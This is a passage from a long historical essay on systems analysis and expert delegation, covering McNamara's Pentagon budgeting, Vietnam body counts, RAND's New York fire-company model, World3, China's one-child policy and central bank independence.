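The study convinced the Air Force that its bases were vulnerable, but not that RAND had the best solution. As Vick and Ashby (2021) explain in *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a history of RAND's work on air bases, the Air Force chose to refuel its bombers in the air instead. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, wanted more long-range B-52s and did not want to depend on foreign bases. Soviet hydrogen bombs also made the proposed refuelling bases more vulnerable. The Air Force's leaders expected the government to pay for the tankers, and it did. RAND had calculated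 how best to use a limited budget, but the generals knew more than the analysts about how far Congress would raise that budget.

Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the recommended defences would also have a limited life, because they would be useless against ballistic missiles that arrived with almost no notice. Two years later, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) recommended about fifty further measures, including shelters for aircraft, which would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. It argued that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane would not deter an attack if the planes could not survive one. A large unprotected force might even invite an attack, because whoever struck first would win.

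This was probably systems analysis at its best. The Air Force had a fairly clear aim, the analysts could measure distances and blast damage, and they found a danger that often didn't show up in official war games because the scenarios included plenty of warning. They also worked for a patron that could reject their recommendation without punishing them for it.

### McNamara's budget

President Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had taught at Harvard Business School, analysed bomber operations during the Second World War and briefly run the Ford Motor Company. He took office in 1961 and made Charles Hitch, RAND's chief economist, the Pentagon's comptroller. Alain Enthoven, a young economist from RAND, joined Hitch and in 1965 became the first Assistant Secretary of Defense for Systems Analysis.

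Before systems analysis, each service worked out what forces it needed and asked for the money. Budget officials then cut the requests, largely by intuition. Missile submarines competed for money with the Navy's other ships, although it made more sense to compare them with the Air Force missiles that did the same job. The budget also covered only one year, so a small sum for developing a new bomber could commit the government to spending billions later.

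Hitch introduced the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS) to deal with these problems. Officials first studied what the forces had to be able to do. They then grouped weapons by purpose, regardless of which service owned them, and projected the forces and their costs over several years. The first year of this programme became the budget request. Enthoven's staff compared the alternatives at each stage.

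McNamara set out the forces he favoured, and his reasons, in Draft Presidential Memoranda. The services could comment on a draft, but he had already chosen the question and suggested the answer. *Civilian control*, a chapter on his reforms, notes that Congress had passed a law in 1958 to put strategy more firmly under the President and his civilian advisers. McNamara used that authority much more fully than earlier Secretaries had.

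Hammond observes in *A Functional Analysis of Defense Department Decision-Making in the McNamara Administration* that few of the techniques were new. The system mattered because a Secretary with the power to make decisions was prepared to use those techniques. The analysts had no power of their own. McNamara could ignore them, and the President or Congress could overrule him.

### How many warheads are enough?

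Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described this work in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* One of their examples was the force needed to deter a Soviet nuclear attack. The aim was "assured destruction", meaning that the United States could still destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after such an attack.

The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book gives the estimates for 100 and 200 warheads, each with the power of a million tons of TNT. McNamara's January 1968 statement to Congress included the same estimates and also covered larger attacks.

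| Warheads that reach their targets | Soviet deaths | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |

The second hundred warheads destroy another 13 per cent of Soviet industry, but going from 400 to 800 adds only 1 per cent, because the warheads hit the largest cities first and then smaller and smaller towns. On these figures, 200 warheads would be enough. If half the American missiles survived a Soviet attack and 80 per cent of the survivors worked, the United States would need 500 single-warhead missiles to deliver 200 warheads.

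This is a good argument against the idea that twice as many warheads make a country twice as safe, but it does not show that 21 per cent of the population is the right number. Going from 400 warheads to 800 would kill another 22 million people, and calling that a small return assumes that it would make little difference to Soviet leaders. Enthoven and Smith admitted that the required level was a "judgment" that the Secretary had reached and the President and Congress had accepted. In 1965, McNamara had asked for the ability to kill a quarter to a third of the population and destroy two thirds of industry, and the requirement later fell without any new evidence that less destruction would deter Soviet leaders.

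The calculation also assumed that the missiles were meant to threaten cities. Some Air Force officers wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles before launch, which would take a much larger force. Enthoven knew that analysis could not avoid such choices. In a passage that Quade and Boucher reprint, he wrote that "value judgments are an integral part of the analysis" and that the analyst should show the policy-maker where they came in.

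In practice, the table served mainly as an argument against building more nuclear weapons. The United States already had about 4,500 long-range weapons in 1967. McNamara had limited the Minuteman missile force to 1,000, fewer than the Air Force wanted, but that number was partly a compromise with the Air Force and its supporters in Congress.

### Counting the dead in Vietnam

*How data wrecked American warfare* (Pimentel, 2025) repeats the common charge that McNamara thought the right data could solve any problem and measured success in Vietnam by body counts and kill ratios. The body count was the number of enemy soldiers that American and allied units reported killing. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, hoped to kill Communist soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, so he needed to know how many were dying.

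In his memoir *In Retrospect*, McNamara defended counting enemy dead. He agreed that nobody could quantify honour or beauty, but wrote that "things you can count, you ought to count", including deaths in a war of attrition. This is reasonable as far as it goes, since a commander who adopts a strategy of attrition must estimate enemy losses to know whether it is working.

The people who counted the dead benefited from high numbers. Company and battalion commanders sent reports up to headquarters in Saigon, and their superiors used the totals to compare commanders. Many officers commanded a unit for only about six months, so they had little time to make an impression. They often had to guess how many people artillery or aircraft had killed, and the enemy carried away many of its dead. They could also easily report a dead civilian as a guerrilla. Soviet factory managers had gamed their output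 targets for similar reasons, for example by reporting half-made goods as output.

The worst known case was probably Operation Speedy Express, which the Ninth Infantry Division carried out in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969. The division reported killing 10,899 enemy soldiers but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. The Army's inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead may have been civilians. When the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, 61 per cent of those who replied said that units had often inflated the body count.

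In RAND's textbook, Quade and Boucher wrote that an analyst comparing ways of eliminating guerrillas must treat civilian deaths as a cost, because they may lead more people to join the guerrillas. A commander who added dead civilians to the body count reported those deaths as a success.

The accuracy of the total is hard to judge. The United States claimed to have killed about 950,000 enemy soldiers. In 1995, the Vietnamese government said 1.1 million of its fighters had died between 1954 and 1975. That figure covers a longer period and probably includes deaths from disease, but it suggests that the American count may have been less exaggerated than many critics thought. If so, the strategy failed despite enormous losses because North Vietnam was willing to bear them.

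Enthoven's office had reached much the same conclusion during the war. In a memorandum of May 1967, later printed in the *Pentagon Papers*, Enthoven considered a request for 200,000 more troops. On the most optimistic assumptions, the extra troops would raise enemy losses to about 3,700 a week, 400 more than the enemy could replace. At that rate, wiping out the enemy's forces would take ten years. But even that was too optimistic, because the enemy started most of the fighting and could reduce its losses by fighting less.

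### Grading the hamlets

In January 1967, the government also introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System to track who controlled the countryside, which a body count could not show. Every month, about 250 American district advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets on 18 indicators of security and development. The grades ran from A to E, with V for hamlets under Communist control. Officials counted everyone in a hamlet graded A, B or C as relatively secure.

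Each adviser graded about 50 hamlets a month and could not visit them all, and many advisers did not speak Vietnamese. They relied heavily on the South Vietnamese district chiefs, who wanted good grades for their districts. The advisers were also supposed to improve the hamlets they graded, so a bad report could look like an admission of failure.

At the end of 1967, the system classified about two thirds of the population as living in relatively secure areas. A few weeks later, Communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. The grades may still have been accurate, since a village could be quiet while soldiers passed nearby on their way to a city. But they could not establish that the United States was winning, and officials had used them as evidence that it was.

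The Simulmatics Corporation, which the Pentagon hired to study the system, found in 1968 that it was fairly reliable for national trends but much less so for individual hamlets. In 1970, officials replaced the advisers' overall judgements with detailed questions about each hamlet, and a computer in Saigon calculated the grades using weights the advisers did not know. This was a sensible way to make gaming harder, although an adviser could still give false answers. In the last years of the war the system showed most of the population as secure, and the countryside probably was safer by then. But hamlet grades were not designed to measure the danger of invasion by an army with tanks, which is how North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975.

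### Who ran the war?

The Systems Analysis office may have reported on the Vietnam War without choosing its strategy, which would reconcile two accounts of its role. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls Vietnam the most infamous failure of the analysts' approach and says the office officially took charge of evaluating progress in 1966. Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of Enthoven and Smith's book, says the office had no part in the main decisions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed Enthoven's informal studies. In some of them, according to Time, Enthoven criticized the reliance on body counts and argued that, even on the inflated figures, the enemy had enough men to fight on for years.

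So it is unfair to blame Enthoven's staff for the attrition strategy, which Westmoreland chose and President Johnson and McNamara accepted. McNamara deserves more of the blame. He had encouraged the military to report progress in numbers, and he went on approving more troops for a strategy he increasingly doubted. He also kept the war largely outside his planning system. PPBS was supposed to show what a decision would cost in later years, but until 1968 the Pentagon budgeted as if the fighting would end by June, so Congress did not see the full expected cost.

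Enthoven and Smith complained that nobody had insisted on a systematic effort to understand the war. They had a point, but also an obvious interest in arguing that the government needed more systems analysis. Better studies might have persuaded Johnson earlier that attrition would fail, but they could not have settled whether an independent South Vietnam was worth the lives it would take.

In RAND's *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy*, Wohlstetter wrote that he had disagreed with American policy, but that the worst disaster of Vietnam might turn out to be the "lessons" people drew from it. He recalled that American advisers had learned from Korea to expect a conventional invasion and had built a South Vietnamese army badly suited to fighting guerrillas.

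### One aircraft for two services

McNamara's best-known mistake in buying weapons was the TFX, later called the F-111. In 1961, the Air Force wanted a fighter-bomber that could fly a long way and then pass under enemy radar at supersonic speed. The Navy wanted a fighter that could circle above its ships for hours and shoot down bombers with long-range missiles. McNamara ordered the two services to develop a single aircraft, with wings that could swing back for high speed. He expected this to save about $1 billion.

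Boeing and General Dynamics competed for the contract, and the services' senior officers preferred Boeing's design. In November 1962, McNamara chose General Dynamics because the Air Force and Navy versions of its design shared more parts and because he thought Boeing's cost estimates were unrealistic. But when government auditors asked for the figures behind his view of the estimates, they found no written cost study, and McNamara said he had relied on his own judgement.

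The Air Force's version had to be long and strong, while the Navy's had to be light enough for an aircraft carrier. The Navy's version became far too heavy, and Congress stopped paying for it in 1968. The Navy then put the missile and radar from the F-111 into a new fighter, the F-14. The Air Force lost three F-111s within about a month of first sending them to Vietnam in 1968, but the aircraft did well there in 1972 and in the Gulf War of 1991. The manufacturer built fewer than 600 of the roughly 1,700 McNamara had planned.

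McNamara also made the Air Force buy the Navy's F-4 Phantom, and that shared aircraft was very successful. But the F-4 already worked on carriers, and it is much easier to fly a carrier aircraft from a runway than to make a heavy bomber light enough for a carrier. A good systems analysis of the TFX would have compared the single design with the most important alternative, which was two aircraft that shared an engine and some equipment. McNamara ruled out that alternative before anyone had made a proper comparison.

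### Why the services resisted

McNamara's analysts, known as the "Whiz Kids", were unpopular. American Heritage's *Why Military Can't Get Figures Right* blames their youth, their methods and an occasional lack of tact. Quade and Boucher quote Mendel Rivers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that on cost-effectiveness grounds the country would be better off going back to bows and arrows. His argument was poor because bows, though cheap, are not very effective against rifles. Officers argued more convincingly that analysts gave too little weight to things they could not easily measure, such as morale or an aircraft's usefulness in an unforeseen war.

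The services also stood to lose power. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business summary of *How Much Is Enough?*, McNamara thought the Secretary, rather than the services, should evaluate military needs and choose how to meet them. He wanted to base decisions on explicit criteria of national interest instead of bargains between institutions. An admiral could therefore lose a ship because of an argument made by a civilian in his thirties, and the services would lose power even if the argument was correct.

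The analysts still depended on the services for much of their information. A later RAND report partly attributed the poor quality of defence analysis to competition for resources, which it compared to guerrilla warfare. A service had good reason to be selective about the figures it supplied if it expected the Secretary's staff to use them against it.

Even so, the analysts improved some important decisions. For years, officials had said that 175 Soviet divisions made it hopeless to defend Western Europe without nuclear weapons. Enthoven's staff noticed that the American army needed nearly a million soldiers to support 16 divisions, while the Soviet army had only about two million soldiers in total, so many of the 175 divisions had to be much smaller than American ones or exist largely on paper. NATO still faced a strong opponent, but it had a reasonable chance of defending itself with conventional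 forces.

McNamara left in February 1968. In 1969, President Nixon gave the job to Melvin Laird, who as a congressman had warned against allowing "cost-effectiveness to cost us our effectiveness". Laird kept PPBS but let the services write the first draft of their own programmes. The Secretary then reviewed the drafts and issued decisions that fed into the five-year plan, as Acquisition Talk's *How McNamara’s top-down structure was flipped, but equally insidious forces prevailed* (2020) describes.

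The analysts could still criticise the services' proposals, but they had lost the advantage of proposing first. Their office survived under new names, as did the five-year plan. In 2003, the Pentagon added "execution" to the system's name to show that it would also include checking results. In March 2024, a commission that Congress had set up recommended replacing the system, partly because it was too slow to keep up with new technology.

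## What happened when systems analysis moved to cities and populations

On 25 August 1965, President Johnson told his cabinet to adopt PPBS, the budgeting system McNamara was using at the Pentagon. In his *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads* (Johnson, 1965), he promised that it would identify national goals "with precision", pick out the most urgent and find the cheapest way to reach them. He added that no system could make decisions for the people in charge. According to *PPBS comes to Washington* (Held, 1966), departments first used it in May 1966, to plan spending for a year that would begin fourteen months later. Johnson soon complained that too many agencies had been slow to set it up.

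Systems analysis worked well on some questions. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare compared ways of preventing early deaths and found that a campaign for seat belts would cost about $90 for each life saved, screening for cervical cancer about $3,500, and a programme against bowel cancer about $43,000. But the department was also considering an arthritis programme that would relieve a great deal of pain while saving almost no lives, and the analysts could not calculate how much pain relief was worth as much as saving one life.

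The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought this kind of difficulty was fundamental. In *PPBS* (1967), he distinguished "pure efficiency", reaching a fixed objective at the lowest cost, from "mixed efficiency", in which the analyst changes the objective to suit the money available and so is no longer just a technician. He also saw a budget as a bargain between people with different aims. One member of Congress may vote for school lunches to feed children and another to sell surplus food. They can agree on the lunches, but might not if they had to agree on the objective first. In 1969 he added that nobody knew how to do programme budgeting.

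The government stopped requiring PPBS submissions from civilian agencies in June 1971. Disputed aims do not fully explain this, because people also disagreed about what the armed forces were for, and the Pentagon kept the system. Allen Schick, a budget specialist, pointed out in 1973 that analysts in most agencies worked apart from the officials who wrote the budget. McNamara had wanted and used the studies, but few civilian department heads did.

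### A formula for fire engines

New York tried something more ambitious in January 1968, when Mayor John Lindsay's administration hired RAND to help its fire department. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives an insider's account, since Peter Kolesar was one of the modellers. Fire alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the department's resources had hardly changed. The researchers rode to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up piles of punched cards.

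RAND's analysts found that adding fire companies (the crews that each run one engine or ladder truck) did not always help. In 1967, New York's fire department put a new company, Engine 85, in the same Bronx firehouse as the overworked Engine 82. A year later, they were the two busiest engines in the city. Dispatchers were supposed to send three engines to every alarm if they could, so Engine 85 spent much of its time as an unneeded extra at rubbish fires and false alarms. RAND suggested sending fewer engines at first to alarm boxes with a record of false alarms.

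The department mainly wanted to know how many companies it needed and where to put them. Kolesar wondered aloud whether there was a simple law for this, and his colleague Edward Blum replied at once that distance is the square root of area. If *n* companies share an area *A*, each covers *A*/*n* on average, and the distance across such a patch grows with its square root. Kolesar and Blum published the result in 1973 as *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances*, after checking it against simulations and real measurements:

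average distance = *c* × √(*A* / *n*)

The constant *c* depends on the street plan and on how the firehouses are spread out. It is 0.5 if the firehouses are scattered at random and engines can drive in a straight line. Twelve companies in 12 square miles would then travel half a mile on average. If the city closes three of them, a quarter of the total, the average distance rises to 0.58 miles, which adds only 14 seconds at 20 miles an hour.

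This changes when companies are already out at other fires, because only available companies count. The table shows the same closures on busier evenings, assuming the number of busy companies stays the same.

| Companies already busy | Average distance with 12 companies | Average distance with 9 companies | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 miles | 0.58 miles | 15% |
| 6 | 0.71 miles | 1.00 mile | 41% |
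| 8 | 0.87 miles | 1.73 miles | 100% |

RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) accounted for this by using the alarm rate and the time spent on each alarm as well as the number of companies. If there are six alarms an hour, each needing two engines for half an hour, six engines are busy on average. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If each alarm needed three engines, nine would be busy on average, and closing three of the twelve would leave none free.

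The epidemiologists Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, say that RAND did assume two engines, although three were standard until late 1974. The assumption was perhaps more realistic than it looks. According to a RAND report, half of the Bronx's companies were typically busy at about eight o'clock on a summer evening, so dispatchers often could not send three. Wolfe, a member of the fire chief's family, quotes the report in a rebuttal, *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*.

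Using the average number of available companies can also underestimate how far engines travel, especially on the busiest evenings. If ten companies are available half the time and two the other half, the average is six, for which the formula gives a distance of 0.71 miles. The true average distance is 0.89 miles, and it is higher still for people who have fires, because more fires happen when fewer engines are free. RAND calculated busy and quiet periods separately, which reduces this error but does not remove it.

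### Who lost their fire companies

To choose where to cut fire companies, RAND sorted neighbourhoods into seven hazard classes and compared response times within each class. An area with faster responses than similar areas could lose a company. Crowded, poor neighbourhoods had many firehouses close together because they had many fires, so this measure could make them look overprotected. Equal travel times are one reasonable standard of fairness, but so is equal risk of dying in a fire, which could require far more companies in the South Bronx than in a quiet suburb.

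The models did not make the final decision. *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s* quotes a passage from the journalist Joe Flood's book *The Fires*, which says that senior chiefs went through the list and took off companies that mattered for reasons not reflected in the data, such as a nearby hospital.

Green and Kolesar say the city closed six companies and moved seven in 1972, and that by 1978 it had closed 24 locations and permanently disbanded ten companies. Wallace (1988), in *A Synergism of Plagues*, counts about 50 firefighting units disbanded or moved away from crowded, high-fire areas between 1972 and 1976. Wolfe reports that the city disbanded 28 companies and opened 23 between 1965 and 1977, and that the Bronx gained ten and lost five. These totals cover different years. Wolfe's also leaves out special units and, because it starts in 1965, includes companies the city added before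 the cuts began.

Many of the closures affected "second sections" like Engine 85, which shared a firehouse with another company. In 1974, the city closed the second sections of Engines 41 and 50 and Ladder 17 in the Bronx, as well as two in Manhattan and one in Brooklyn. Other changes were less serious than they sounded. In 1972, a new company, Ladder 58, replaced the second section of Ladder 27 at the same address.

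### Did the closures burn the Bronx?

The Bronx lost more than 100,000 homes between 1970 and 1981, a fifth of its housing. Rodrick Wallace argues that the fire service cuts set off an epidemic of fires and abandonment. In his account, when a fire gets out of control, neighbouring landlords give up on their buildings, and the families who leave crowd into the next district, where overcrowding causes more fires. His index of fire damage levelled off between 1968 and 1972, after the city added about 20 companies, and rose again after the closures. Engine companies spent 63,000 hours fighting building fires in 1976, up from 44,000 in 1972.

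The timing fits, but a lot else went wrong in those years. The department's staff fell from 14,700 to 10,200 between 1970 and 1976, and individual crews shrank by 20 to 25 per cent, which probably mattered more than the closures. Wolfe also gives figures that are hard to reconcile with a collapse of fire protection. Building fires rose by 28 per cent in the Bronx between 1969 and 1976, compared with 20 per cent citywide. Fire deaths in the city peaked at 310 in 1970, before the cuts, and were 289 in 1976, though the population had fallen by then.

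The modellers had assumed that faster arrival saved lives and property, but did not know how much. One of them, Edward Ignall, asked in a memo what a minute of response time was worth. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* later found that the share of fires already serious when a company arrived typically rose by about 5 per cent for each extra mile. In the example with six busy companies, the closures add 0.3 miles, which would raise that share by about 1.5 per cent, far too small an increase to explain the destruction of a borough. But this estimate counts only the delay before a company arrives, and leaves out both the fires that spread because too few firefighters came and the abandonment that followed.

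Another explanation for the fires is that landlords profited from them. In *Fighting Fire*, Ansfield (2025) describes how new public-private insurance plans let owners insure buildings for more than they were worth. An owner whose building would sell for $20,000 but was insured for $60,000 could make $40,000 from a fire. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx* describes one landlord, Carmine Lanni, who bought cheap buildings and collected the rent while cutting services. Public housing in the same neighbourhoods mostly survived, which supports Ansfield's argument, although its concrete towers were also harder to burn.

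Nobody knows how many of the fires were arson. In 1977 a fire chief estimated that 25 to 40 per cent of building fires would prove deliberate if investigators could examine them all. Wallace and Wallace say that proven arson was always a small share, but arson is hard to prove. Both explanations may be right, since a landlord's fire does more damage when the engines come late.

Critics also disagree about motives. Penguin Random House's summary of Flood's *The Fires* blames an "intentional withdrawal of fire protection" from the poorest neighbourhoods and says that more than 600,000 people lost their homes. *The Fires Next Time*, a review in New Politics, describes Flood's argument as less sinister, one in which a mayor and a fire chief trusted a reassuring model when money was short, and criticises him for leaving out race. The Wallaces think officials deliberately ran down poor black and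 Puerto Rican areas, a policy known as "planned shrinkage". Roger Starr, the city's housing chief, openly proposed this policy, but in 1976, after most of the closures.

Unions and residents sued the city in 1972 and 1974, claiming that it had chosen which companies to close based on race. Judges refused to stop the closures while the cases were pending, and the plaintiffs later dropped their suits, so no court decided whether the claim was true. Green and Kolesar say the strong analysis behind the closures helped to defeat the lawsuits.

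The city did not adopt some of RAND's better advice. The researchers had noticed that the same number of fire companies was on duty at all hours, although fires peaked in the evening. They proposed several ways to match staffing to demand, but the firefighters' union blocked them all. RAND's models probably helped direct cuts at places that could not withstand them, but the city's shortage of money and the profits from arson would have done great damage even without the models.

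### A model of the whole world

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked on wartime gun controls and an early air-defence computer before he began to model cities. In 1970, the Club of Rome, a group of businessmen, officials and scientists, asked for his help with global problems. His colleague Dennis Meadows led a team that turned Forrester's first sketches into a computer model called World3 and published the results in *The Limits to Growth* in 1972.

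World3 simulates population, industrial capital, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources from 1900 to 2100. Each affects the others, often after a delay. In the "standard run", which assumes no major change in behaviour, industry and population grow into the twenty-first century and then fall steeply.

The fall begins when good ores run out and industry has to use more of its equipment to extract what is left. Suppose an economy has 300 machines that produce 100 units of output a year. It invests a quarter of that output in 25 new machines, and 21 old ones wear out, so it grows. If mining then takes up 30 per cent of the machines, output falls to 70 and the economy can build only 17.5 new machines, fewer than it needs to replace the old ones, so it has even less to invest the next year. Farms in the model depend on industry for fertiliser and machinery, so food production falls too, and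 death rates rise.

The book also showed how quickly growth uses up a fixed stock. If a reserve would last *S* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate *g*, it lasts

*T* = ln(1 + *gS*) / *g*

Known reserves of chromium would last 420 years at the current rate of use. If use grew by 2.6 per cent a year, they would last 95 years, and reserves five times as large would last 154.

The arithmetic is correct, but economists objected that metal reserves, like Hubbert's oil, are not a fixed stock, and that people can recycle or replace a scarce metal. William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that none of the relationships in Forrester's earlier version of the model came from real data. Researchers at the University of Sussex found that the model no longer produced a collapse if technology steadily improved resource supply and pollution control by one or two per cent a year. Meadows's team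 replied that nobody could count on such progress continuing forever. The forecast therefore depended largely on whether technology would keep ahead of scarcity, which the model could not determine because each side had to enter its own assumption about it.

Recent comparisons with data are less conclusive than they sound. In 2008, the Australian researcher Graham Turner found that thirty years of data matched the standard run quite well. In 2021, Gaya Herrington found a closer match with two other scenarios. One assumes twice the resources and ends in collapse from pollution, and the other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a much milder decline. The scenarios hardly differ before about 2020, so the data so far mostly confirm the growth that most people already expected. In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3 to fit newer data and still found a peak and a decline,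 which a model built around fixed limits is likely to produce.

World3 also represented the world as a single population with average food and income. The team recommended holding population and capital steady, which people in rich countries could accept much more easily than people in India. Because the model did not separate countries, the team could not use it to work out which ones should give up growth.

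### From missiles to families

Song Jian designed control systems for Chinese missiles. At a conference in Helsinki in 1978, he came across European work that applied control theory to population, in the spirit of *The Limits to Growth*. Mao's government had suppressed demography for years but had protected its weapons scientists, so Song had better computers and far more prestige than the social scientists who worked on population. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh tells the story in *Just One Child* (2008).

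His group's model moved each age group forward by a year, subtracted deaths and added births:

births = *β* × Σ *k*(*a*) *h*(*a*) *N*(*a*)

Here *N*(*a*) is the number of people aged *a*, *k*(*a*) is the share who are women, and *h*(*a*) describes how a woman's births are spread over her life. Song treated the number of children per woman, *β*, as the control, much as a missile engineer treats the angle of a fin.

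He calculated that at three children per woman, China would have more than four billion people by 2080. If every couple had only one child from 1985, the population would peak at just over a billion and fall to about 370 million. His group put the ideal population in a hundred years at 650 to 700 million.

The calculations were standard demography, but the frightening forecast assumed that women would go on having three children each, when the number had already fallen from 5.8 in 1970 to about 2.7 in 1978. The estimate of the ideal population depended on guesses about future farming and on judgments about how well people ought to live. People can also object to being controlled, unlike the fins that steer a missile. In September 1980, the Communist Party asked its members to have only one child. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people, many of them under pressure or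 by force. Many rural families badly wanted a son to work the land and support them in old age, and from 1984 many provinces let couples whose first child was a girl have a second.

Most of the fall in China's births came before the one-child policy, during a 1970s campaign, also often coercive, for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. The demographers Wang Feng, Yong Cai and Baochang Gu therefore reject the official claim that the policy prevented 400 million births. Daniel Goodkind, also a demographer, thinks such critics underestimate the effect of China's birth restrictions as a whole. The best direct evidence comes from Yicheng, a county that from 1985 let couples have two children if they married late and waited between births. Its population grew slightly more slowly than the country's between 1982 and 2000, though one county is limited evidence.

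Greenhalgh argues that Song's projections made one child for nearly everyone look like the only scientific choice, and that warnings about ageing and rural labour got little attention as a result. Liang Zhongtang, who had proposed the two-child alternative that Yicheng tried, later argued that China's leaders had made up their minds before Song had much influence. The dates partly support Liang. Senior officials were already promoting one-child families in 1979, before Song's figures reached the national newspapers early in 1980. The leaders also wanted income per head to rise quickly by 2000. Song probably did not give them the idea of a one-child policy, but he made it easier to apply the policy to the countryside and to dismiss objections as unscientific.

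The government allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021. The population began to shrink in 2022.

### Problems that nobody can finish solving

In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, explained why they thought such projects kept going wrong. They called social problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of chess or engineering. A chess player knows the goal is checkmate and can stop there. People trying to reduce poverty disagree about whether the problem is low wages, bad schools or discrimination, and each description implies a different remedy. They stop when they run out of time, money or patience, because there is always more they could do. They also cannot experiment freely, since every attempt changes people's lives in ways nobody can fully undo.

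The New York fires fit this description quite well. RAND treated them as a problem of distance, the Wallaces as a problem of contagion and Ansfield as a problem of insurance, and each would have spent the city's money differently. The one-child policy fits even better, because parents cannot go back and have the children a government forbade, even if it later changes the policy.

But people can use Rittel and Webber's argument to excuse ordinary mistakes. Song's failure to allow for falling fertility was one, and a demographer could have corrected it without settling what families are for. RAND made another when it based its travel times on 15 vehicles, 11 of them in Lower Manhattan and none of them a fire engine. Many social problems also contain tame ones. A simulation of ambulances in one Brooklyn hospital district showed that they would reach patients sooner if they waited near the patients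 instead of at the hospital. New York began to park them on the street, and was still doing so more than thirty years later.

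## When delegation to experts has worked

Governments also leave many decisions to experts with good results. Three well-known examples are independent central banks, the expert panels of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the campaign that eradicated smallpox. The failures described so far could make delegation look worse than it is if people mainly remember the technocratic projects that went badly, but choosing famous successes creates the opposite bias. These cases therefore cannot show how often delegation works, though they can show what successful delegation looked like.

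| | Central banks | Ozone panels | Smallpox programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Keep inflation low, in some countries alongside other goals | Advise governments on which chemicals to phase out, and how fast | End transmission everywhere within ten years |
| Measure of success | Inflation compared with the target | Production of the chemicals, and their concentration in the air | Number of cases |
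| Speed of feedback | Monthly price figures, though a change in interest rates takes a year or two to have its full effect | A year or so for production, decades for the ozone layer | Two or three weeks |
| Who could overrule the experts | Legislatures, which can change the mandate | The governments that signed the treaty | Each national government |
| Result | Average inflation of about 3% in the countries with the most independent banks and 8% in those with the least, 1955–88 | A fall of about 99% in production of the controlled chemicals | 10 to 15 million cases in 1967, and no natural case since 1977 |

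### Protecting central banks from their governments

The main economic argument for independent central banks concerns temptation more than knowledge. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, trace it to a 1983 model by Robert Barro and David Gordon. In a simple version, a government tries to maximise

*b*(π − πᵉ) − (*a*/2)π²

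Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. The first term is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which raises output for a while. The second term is the harm inflation does. Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing inflation of *b*/*a*. If *b* is 4 and *a* is 1, it chooses 4 per cent. But people can work this out too, so they expect 4 per cent, output does not rise, and the country has a loss of 8.

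In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker's *a* is 4, inflation is 1 per cent and the public's loss falls from 8 to 0.5. But such a banker will also do less to fight a recession.

The inflation averages in the table come from Alesina and Summers (1993), *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, which compared 16 rich countries. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank, but growth and unemployment differed little. This suggested that a country could make its central bank independent without giving up much growth or employment.

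A comparison of sixteen countries can't establish that independence caused low inflation. Germany had a very independent bank and low inflation, but Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have voted for low inflation anyway. The Congressional Research Service review *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly argues that such studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation, not the ultimate one.

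Later researchers followed countries before and after they changed their laws. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) examines 89 reforms and finds that inflation varied about a quarter less five to nine years afterwards. The study adjusts as far as it can for the fact that countries often reform because inflation is already high, and very high inflation tends to fall anyway. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, which covers 155 countries, also finds a benefit, though it is not large and takes about ten years to appear in full. The Cyprus Mail article *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reports that an average reform improved how closely inflation matched its target by 6 per cent. Another causal analysis, *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (2020), found no strong evidence that long periods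 of independence necessarily lower inflation.

The results may be mixed partly because a central bank's legal independence is a poor guide to its independence in practice. Bolhuis and colleagues read news reports about 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 countries since 2000, and judged 50 of them politically motivated. Legal independence did not predict which countries had the most political changes. After such a change, interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a time, so interference does give a government something it wants. If the new governor also had unorthodox views, long-run inflation expectations rose by half a percentage point to a full point.

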